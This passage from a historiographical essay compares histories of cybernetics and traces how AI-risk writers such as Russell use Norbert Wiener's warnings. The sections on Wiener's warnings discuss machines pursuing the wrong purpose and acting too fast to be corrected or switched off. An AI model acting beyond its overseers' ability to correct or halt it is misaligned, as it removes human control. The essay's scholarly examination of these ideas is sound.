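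*The Birth of Cybernetics* also suggests which histories Pickering now uses. He cites Galison for the predictor and Kline for the later course of the field, and his bibliography includes Pias's edition of the Macy transcripts but neither of Heims's books. The omission may reflect only a lack of space, since the piece is a short introduction to the 1943 paper about purpose.

Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) comes closest to replacing Heims on the American side. It traces the "rise, fall, and reinvention of cybernetics", in Kline's words as quoted in the British Society for Literature and Science's *Kline, Ronald R, The Cybernetics Moment* (2017), alongside information theory, from the late 1940s to the 1970s. The engineer Claude Shannon developed information theory, which measures information by how much uncertainty a message removes. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit,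 whatever the toss was meant to decide. Kline explains that Wiener was more interested in filtering signals out of noise to predict how they would change next, the problem he had faced with the bomber. Shannon's narrower theory became a standard engineering tool, while Wiener's larger programme was never formulated as precisely.

Kline gives several reasons why cybernetics declined. The Los Angeles Review of Books picks out two: words such as "feedback" and "information" passed into everyday speech, and the link with science fiction and the counterculture put off some scholars. David Auerbach, in *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, for Issues in Science and Technology, stresses a third, that the founders died and a younger generation had less sympathy for the field. Cybernetics also faced competition from artificial intelligence. McCarthy, the sharpest critic of Heims's double biography,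 said that he and his fellow organisers of a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College invented that term to set their work apart from cybernetics. Kline, who worked extensively in archives, also reports that the CIA helped to create the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964, partly because the Soviet Union had taken up the subject.

Kline's reviewers say little about what he owed to Heims. Peters, reviewing *The Cybernetics Moment, or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, calls it "the first authoritative history of American cybernetics" and names seven scholars whose commentary Kline weaves into his own. Heims is not among them, though the list ends with "etc." Auerbach compares Kline with Pickering, whose book he calls "flawed", and with two other historians, but not with Heims. The Los Angeles Review of Books went further and counted Kline's book and Thomas Rid's *Rise of the Machines*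 as "the first two histories of the movement". These reviews don't show whether Kline cited Heims, but they suggest that by the late 2010s a well-informed reviewer could write about the history of cybernetics without thinking of Heims.

Müller had written in 2008 that Heims gave the first fuller account of cybernetics in the United States. The two statements are compatible only if a history of the movement must follow it through its decline, which Heims's book on ten conferences did not attempt. Even so, the omission is odd in the Los Angeles Review of Books essay, which discusses the Macy transcripts at length.

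### The transcripts and the anthropologists

Those transcripts had been hard to find. According to Müller, few public libraries held the five published volumes, especially in Europe, until Pias republished them in 2003. The University of Chicago Press later reissued them. Readers can now follow the participants as they argue over whether the brain is digital, and then over what "digital" means, until the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gives up on a definition and proposes using the words "as best we can". The Los Angeles Review of Books places this scene at the second conference, but the published transcripts begin with the sixth, so the reviewer probably meant the second volume.

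Müller used the published texts to test Heims's view that the group was working on a design for postwar America, and found only partial support for it. The participants talked far more often about whether their theoretical tools were sound and how to extend them than about any concrete plan for society. The correction is real but limited, because the texts cover only the last five meetings, and influence over grants and careers would leave little trace in a discussion of the nervous system. Müller kept much of Heims's account, agreeing that cybernetics was the achievement of the whole Macy group and that nobody before Heims had properly described how important the conferences were to it.

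Replying to commentators on his book *Code*, Geoghegan describes Heims as gifted and insightful but objects to his account of the direction in which ideas travelled. He says Heims frequently presented human scientists as "an audience for a cybernetic kernel" that came from natural science and engineering. The publisher's summary of Heims's book gives this some support, since it describes people meeting to explore the use of scientific ideas that had already emerged in the war years. The same summary says that Heims paid special attention to Bateson, so Geoghegan's complaint must be about the role Heims gave anthropologists rather than any neglect of them.

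Geoghegan starts his story earlier. His doctoral dissertation, *The Cybernetic Apparatus* (2012), examined Rockefeller Foundation programmes that used new media instruments to reform the sciences between the 1910s and the 1940s. In *Code* he looks at the research that Mead and Bateson organised in the 1930s and early 1940s, including their work in Bali with film, photography and tape recorders. He thinks anthropologists had outlined much of what later writers found radical in cybernetics, such as its doubts about a self-contained, self-governing individual, before engineers took an interest. He also believes there would have been no "cybernetics moment" without Mead, Bateson and a few sympathetic foundation officers. He takes that phrase from Kline, whose book he calls indispensable.

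Bateson and Mead did not talk this way themselves, which is a difficulty for Geoghegan's argument. Bateson's separate meeting of September 1946 looks very much like an attempt to gather an audience for Wiener and von Neumann. Geoghegan answers, from the two anthropologists' letters and unpublished papers, that they played down their own contribution and sometimes gave their mathematical colleagues too much credit. Engineering had the prestige and the money, so they had good reason to present their ideas as its products. If he is right, Heims was especially likely to give the mathematicians too much credit as well, because he relied on participants' memories. But Geoghegan offers this as his impression, and an anthropologist who held an idea in 1938 did not necessarily pass it on to an engineer in 1946. A letter in which Wiener or McCulloch credits Mead or Bateson with such an idea would make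 his case much stronger.

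## Do today's accounts of Wiener's AI warnings draw on Heims?

Müller and Geoghegan had to deal with Heims because they were writing about the people he had studied. A writer on the risks of AI can skip all three, because Wiener published his warnings about machines himself, in plain English, and they are still easy to find. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) quotes one of these warnings early in his case for redesigning AI. His notes on Wiener cite three of Wiener's own works and no biographer.

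### What Wiener warned about

Wiener warned about job losses in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He expected fairly cheap computers to run whole factories, using photoelectric cells and thermometers to sense and motors to act. In the revised edition, he wrote that machines would take over low-level judgment in offices as well as on assembly lines. He argued that, whatever one thinks about a machine's feelings, it is the exact economic equivalent of a slave, and anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its terms. The resulting unemployment would make the Depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He thought the change would take ten to twenty years, or less than five if a major war forced the government to automate quickly.

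Wiener made exceptions for corner groceries and garages, which were too small to pay for the machines, and for farm work, which was too varied. By 1954 he was a little less gloomy, because at two large meetings with business managers he had found many of them aware of the danger.

In his draft review of Heims's double biography, McCarthy wrote that Wiener believed automatic factories would replace most manual labour before 1970. Wiener meant only repetitive factory work, but McCarthy reported the timetable roughly correctly, and Wiener's forecast proved wrong. McCarthy thought Wiener had perhaps overlooked how much such machines would need pattern matching and heuristics, the rules of thumb a program uses when it cannot check every possibility. He added that Wiener had few concrete proposals for the unemployed. He did not mention Wiener's other warning, about machines that pursue the wrong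 purpose, which Russell quotes.

Wiener (1960) gave an everyday example of it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. The owner of a bottle factory wants to make money, but he programs the factory for maximum productivity. It makes more bottles than he can sell, and the unsold stock bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The factory worked properly, but the owner's instruction was only a rough substitute for what he wanted, and he found out too late. Wiener cared as much about the delay as about the bad instruction, since an owner who notices in time can switch the factory off, but an off switch is little use to an owner who cannot tell when to press it. He compared the owner's position to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about where his limbs are, so that he cannot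 stand up.

Machines that learn make this harder. Wiener described checkers programs developed at IBM that reviewed their past games and adjusted the weight they gave to factors such as the mobility of the pieces. After ten to twenty hours of learning, they could beat the person who had programmed them. The programmer had chosen the factors but no longer had a working understanding of why the program chose one move over another.

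Wiener returned to the problem in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he said it depended on who handles the feedback. If a machine does all the checking against the goal and nobody can inspect it until it finishes, its designer has to foresee every step. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could grab before it hit a tree. He didn't think "failsafe" devices were enough either. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it fails, but only after recognising that it might explode.

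The two warnings have different victims. A factory owner who replaces his workers with machines gets what he wants but harms the workers, while the owner of the bottle factory ruins himself.

Wiener also came to fear the machines themselves more. In 1954 he already compared machines that follow instructions literally to the monkey's paw, a talisman in a horror story by W. W. Jacobs that grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death. But he thought the main danger was that people would use machines to control other people. He told readers not to take too seriously the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had imagined machines conquering mankind. By 1960 he thought the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming "nearer and nearer".

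### What Heims told readers in 1989

Heims introduced the 1989 London reissue of the 1954 text of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. His introduction contrasts Wiener with G. H. Hardy, the Cambridge mathematician who had been Wiener's mentor. Hardy had written in 1940 that real mathematics was harmless and had no effect on war. Wiener called this escapism, and thought an effective mathematician was as dangerous as a possible armourer, however innocent his motives. Heims also describes how Wiener resigned from the National Academy of Sciences to protect his independence, and how most of his colleagues dismissed him as an eccentric outside mathematics. The introduction does not mention von Neumann, whom Heims had contrasted with Wiener in the double biography.

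Heims mentions both the 1960 article and *God and Golem, Inc.*, but only as further work on the ethics of technology. He leaves out the warning about purposes that both contain, as well as the monkey's paw, which is in the book he was introducing. He does borrow a phrase from near the end of the 1960 article, where Wiener wrote that a scientist who wants to know whether science is serving human ends must attempt "an imaginative forward glance at history". Heims turns this into advice that engineers should try to work out what an invention will do to people before they announce it.

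Heims thought the most pointed question was who benefits from a machine. His examples were the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's account of compulsive programmers, the historian David Noble's study of machinists who lost their skills to automated tools, and American plans for fighting a long nuclear war by computer. These are good examples of what Wiener feared in 1950, but none resembles the bottle factory. Someone who knew Wiener only from this introduction would have learned almost nothing about the warning in *Human Compatible*.

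The introduction is more useful on how *The Human Use of Human Beings* changed between editions. In the first edition, Wiener called the book a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings". Heims found the 1954 version tidier and less political. He was not surprised that a publisher would want this at the height of Senator Joseph McCarthy's anti-Communist campaign, but he missed the old bluntness, so he reprinted the closing pages of the 1950 edition in an appendix, alongside *A Scientist Rebels*. In those pages Wiener accuses American leaders of fighting Communism with institutions much like its own.

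### Where AI writers find Wiener

Today's writers could have found Wiener's warnings in Heims, in a later biography such as Conway and Siegelman's *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, or in Wiener's own work. Heims's influence is hardest to trace through the later biographies. Conway and Siegelman cite him often, so a writer who relied on their book could pass on his research without mentioning him.

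Russell cites Wiener directly, using the 1960 article for the warning about purposes, and *The Human Use of Human Beings* and *God and Golem, Inc.* in his notes on machines that might gain control over people. He describes *God and Golem, Inc.* as an update that Wiener wrote after he came to take the possibility of intelligent machines more seriously. Russell's acknowledgements do not name Heims.

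Russell slightly misquotes Wiener. In *Science*, Wiener wrote of a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere", which Russell quotes as "cannot interfere effectively". The wording could have come from a secondary source, but a copying error is just as likely. More importantly, Russell uses an ellipsis to cut the explanation that follows, in which Wiener says the machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the information to step in before it is over. The shortened quotation keeps the warning about the wrong purpose but omits the reason nobody can correct it in time.

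Russell also writes that Wiener had just seen Arthur Samuel's checkers program and that this led him to write the article. Wiener doesn't describe watching the program in the article, and he relies on "those who have played with" such machines for his view of its originality. Russell may well be right, but a biography would be a better source for this than the article he cites.

In his acknowledgements, Russell thanks his agent, John Brockman, for encouraging him to write something. Brockman also edited *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of essays on AI and another of the recent books that revived interest in Wiener. Russell cites one of its essays in his notes. The two books are therefore not quite independent signs of a revival, though this doesn't show that Brockman led Russell to Wiener.

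*Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever* (Lloyd, 2019), the first chapter of *Possible Minds*, responds directly to Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Lloyd calls the book both "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong". He singles out its reminder that a democracy endangers itself when it fights totalitarianism with totalitarian weapons. That reminder is very close to the pages Heims reprinted in 1989. But Lloyd could have read those pages in the 1950 edition, and Wiener kept some of the comparison in the 1954 edition, so the resemblance is not evidence that Lloyd used Heims.

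Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem* (2020), about the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people intend, introduced the 75th-anniversary edition of Wiener's book, which HarperCollins published in September 2025. Heims had introduced the 1989 edition. Christian's involvement shows a close interest in Wiener's own text, but not which historians he relied on. The blurb presents the book as an early account of the dilemmas around AI, and says Wiener ended it in 1950 by warning that we will never get the right answers unless we ask the right questions. Heims's appendix shows that the 1950 edition ended with politics, and with the hope of an America in which a person could become fully human. In the 1954 text, the line about questions comes near the end of the second-to-last chapter.

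A contributor to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, quoted the 1960 article at length in a post titled *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*. The contributor was "struck by the strong overlap" with what the forum had been discussing, which suggests that this person had learned the ideas elsewhere and only later found them in Wiener.

Nemenyi's 2023 essay in *Radical Philosophy*, *Robot Makes Free*, focuses more on labour and power. It draws on Wiener's books and on a talk he gave in May 1950 before a student performance at MIT of *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that gave English the word "robot". Wiener brought a motorised buggy on stage that followed his torch and drove repeatedly into the curtain. He told the audience that an aeroplane factory of the future would need two dozen robots and one human to tell them what to do. Nemenyi concludes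 that Wiener's automatic machine has no ends of its own and is the puppet of its programmer. This fits the buggy well but the 1960 article less well, because there Wiener says that the checkers programs have escaped their makers' complete control.

Other writers have discussed Wiener without relying on his warning about purposes. Hill (2015), in *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery*, praises his outspoken ethical stands on technology, and this portrait of Wiener is the closest of these to Heims's. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mentions Wiener mainly to recall McCarthy's wish to keep AI separate from cybernetics.

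### Refusing and serving

Wiener's warnings can be found in his own writing. Heims added the contrast between Wiener, who refused military work, and von Neumann, who took it on. Russell doesn't apply this contrast to AI when he introduces the warning, though it would be easy to cast researchers who walk away as Wieners and those who stay as von Neumanns. He presents Wiener there as a legendary professor and a leading mathematician, and doesn't mention the refusal. Russell's notes on the history of AI mention von Neumann for his part in early computer design and game theory.

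In the 1960 article, Wiener disagrees with von Neumann about strategy, and neither man appears more moral for his position. In von Neumann's theory of games, a player prepares for the best move an opponent could make. Wiener thought this worked for noughts and crosses but described war and the checkers programs poorly. Admiral Nelson could be bold because he knew from past battles how inexperienced his enemies were, and he would have fought a long and possibly losing campaign if he had assumed they were perfect.

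In his 1989 introduction to Wiener, Heims extended Wiener's refusal to a later generation, praising "principled scientists and engineers" who had refused in the same spirit to work on computer systems for nuclear war or on President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence. McCarthy had complained that the double biography assumed what it set out to prove, and the complaint applies here too. Heims called these schemes "mad" shortly after admitting that a proper critique would require a deep analysis of world politics, which he did not attempt. An engineer who believed that a missile shield would save lives could also have called himself principled. Likewise, treating the researcher who leaves an AI company as the one with a conscience assumes that staying does more harm than good, which a colleague who stays to make the systems safer disputes.

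The charge that Heims saw the two men in black and white also applies to today's accounts, and his own introduction helps to answer it. Heims notes there that Wiener stayed for many years at MIT, which was deeply involved in the government research he criticised, and went on sharing his ideas with colleagues. Wiener turned down particular kinds of work but kept his job, so an AI researcher who refuses a weapons contract but stays with the company is more like him than one who resigns.

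The warning about purposes is a poor argument for refusal. Wiener refused to help with missiles in 1947 because he expected them to do just what their builders intended. But nobody intends the harm in the bottle factory, so a better design might prevent it. Russell proposes machines that are uncertain what people want, and so ask permission, accept correction and let people switch them off. Wiener wrote in 1964 that studying how to make automata was a legitimate use of human curiosity. He reserved his scorn for "gadget worshipers", who like machines partly because they can blame a machine for a dangerous decision.
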